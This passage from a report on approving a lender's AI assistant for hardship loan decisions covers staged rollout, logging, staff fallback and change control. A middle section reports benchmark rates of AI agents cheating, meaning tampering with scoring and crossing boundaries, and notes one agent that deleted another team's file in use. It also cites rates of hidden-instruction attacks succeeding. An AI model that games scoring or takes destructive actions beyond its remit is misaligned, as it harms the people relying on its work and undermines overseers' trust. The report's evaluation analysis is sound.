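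Switching the assistant off is easier than handling the applications without it. At ten minutes per application, the usual 548 a day would take staff about 91 hours, or 13 people working seven hours each. With only six people, the backlog would grow by almost 300 applications a day. This is not a problem during the pilot, because staff still decide 90% of applications. But as the assistant takes over, the lender will want to move those people to other jobs, which weakens the fallback just as the possible loss grows. The committee could prevent this by making a minimum number of trained staff a condition of approval.

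To repair the damage, the lender also has to find the borrowers it wrongly refused, which requires a log of what the assistant read and decided. WatersTechnology's *A third of banks do not maintain logs for GenAI models* reports that about half of banks keep logs mainly for audits or investigations after something goes wrong. Only one respondent, a specialist European lender, keeps and reviews a complete record. Unread logs are enough to find the affected borrowers later, but they won't help anyone notice the problem sooner.

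### What reopens the decision

An approval covers one version of a tool doing a particular job with particular data. If the version, job or data changes, some of the evidence for the approval may no longer apply.

The Federal Reserve recommends reviewing existing controls when a bank extends a model to a new use. If the lender extended the assistant from personal loans to mortgages, reviewers who had caught nine in ten errors on personal loans might not know the mortgage rules. New data, such as a link to government benefit records, could improve decisions but also introduce mismatched names, which the assistant has never handled.

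The supplier's next model may be the largest change, even if its name is almost the same. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026 by the AI safety company Gray Swan, includes a test of how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Cheating here includes tampering with the scoring and crossing a boundary the agent should respect (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). One agent, told to free up space in shared storage, deleted a large file that another team was still using. The table shows seven of the 20 models.

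| Company | Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Google | Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Google | Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Google | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated almost eight times as often as its Gemini 4 Neon, so a model's supplier is a weak predictor of its behavior. The test has only 25 scenarios, and Faisal gives a confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5. The small difference between OpenAI's two models may therefore be due to chance, but the differences among Google's models are too large for chance to explain.

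A model can also do well on one test and badly on another. Google's newest models were among the best at resisting hidden instructions in the text they read. *AI 作弊率测试出炉* (2026), a Chinese news report from 东方财富网, puts the success rate of such attacks at 2.3% against Gemini 4 Argon and 64.7% against Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro.

Gray Swan pays for its public tests itself but also sells private ones to AI developers, which gives it some reason to please them. The true cheating rates may also be higher than reported if its grading misses some cases. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* presents the institute's own cheating rates as lower bounds for this reason. The lender can use the tracker to choose models to try, but it still has to test each one on its own cases because none of Gray Swan's scenarios involves hardship applications.

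### Agreeing on changes in advance

Repeating the full validation for every update would be slow if the supplier changes its model four times a year. For medical devices that use AI, the FDA allows a quicker route called a predetermined change control plan. In the plan, the manufacturer describes the changes it expects to make, how it will develop and test them, and their possible benefits and risks. The FDA reviews the plan along with the device. The manufacturer can then make the planned changes without a new application if it follows the agreed method and the results meet the agreed standard. Other significant changes generally still need FDA review.

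For example, the maker of software that detects strokes on brain scans might plan to retrain it for new types of scanner. The plan would state how many scans the maker will test the new version on and how many strokes it must find. Congress gave the FDA explicit authority over such plans in 2022, and the agency issued final guidance on them for AI-enabled devices in December 2024.

The lender could agree on a similar plan with its committee. An update could go live without another meeting if it passed the secret test cases, passed on every letter that mentioned a death, and showed no new gap between groups of borrowers. But unlike a device manufacturer, the lender doesn't control the updates it receives, so the plan works only if its contract lets it stay on the old version until testing ends.

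Each update should also perform as well as the version the committee originally approved, not just the one before it. If the plan allowed each update to lower the share of correct decisions by half a percentage point from the previous version, four updates in a year could lower it by two points.

### A conditional approval for the assistant

With 30,000 clean tests, the committee cannot approve the assistant for full use without human review. It could instead make the following decision.

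| Part | Decision |
|---|---|
| Use | The assistant may decide hardship applications on personal loans. It passes letters that mention a death or domestic violence to a person. |
| Evidence | The tests support a limit of 20 wrongful refusals a year at full volume. A bad supplier update could cost $8.2 million. |
| Stage 1 | The assistant runs in parallel for a month. Reviewers must catch at least 45 of 46 planted wrongful refusals. |
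| Stage 2 | The assistant receives 55 randomly chosen applications a day. A person reviews every refusal before the borrower gets it. |
| Stage 3 | Full volume begins once staff have stopped a simulated bad update within a day, on a weekday and on a Sunday. Review of refusals continues. |
| Stage 4 | Review of every refusal ends only after 300,000 clean tests of the version in use. |
| Pause | The duty manager stops the assistant if the morning check shows unexplained changes or a wrongful refusal reaches a borrower. |
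| Changes | Supplier updates follow the agreed plan. Any new use returns to the committee. |
| Fallback | The lender logs every decision and keeps 13 people trained to take over. |
| Expiry | The approval ends after six months unless the committee renews it. |

In stage 2, the volume cap keeps wrongful refusals to at most two a year, and the loss from a bad update near $820,000, even if reviewers catch nothing. The lower limit of one in 100,000 decisions depends on the reviewers, so the committee wants to test them in stage 1. If they catch 90% of wrongful refusals, the expected number that reach borrowers in stage 2 is at most one every five years, so even one would be surprising enough to justify a pause.

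At full volume, the assistant might make 20 wrongful refusals a year and reviewers would miss two of them, just within the tolerance. This calculation combines two 95% limits, so the chance that at least one is wrong could be as high as 10%. The committee could ask for more tests or more planted cases if it wanted a wider margin.

The $8.2 million loss also remains possible in stage 3. The drills show that staff can stop a bad update within a day, but not that they always will. If a bad update happens once in 50 years and the morning check fails to stop one in ten, the lender would face the full loss about once in 500 years. The committee should state in writing that it accepts this risk, because its $1 million criterion applies only when the controls work.

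Stage 4 could take a long time to reach, since the lender needs another 270,000 clean tests and has to rerun the full set after each update. Until then, the lender has to pay for about 46 hours of review every day. If the review costs more than the assistant saves, the lender should keep the assistant at a lower volume or let the approval expire.
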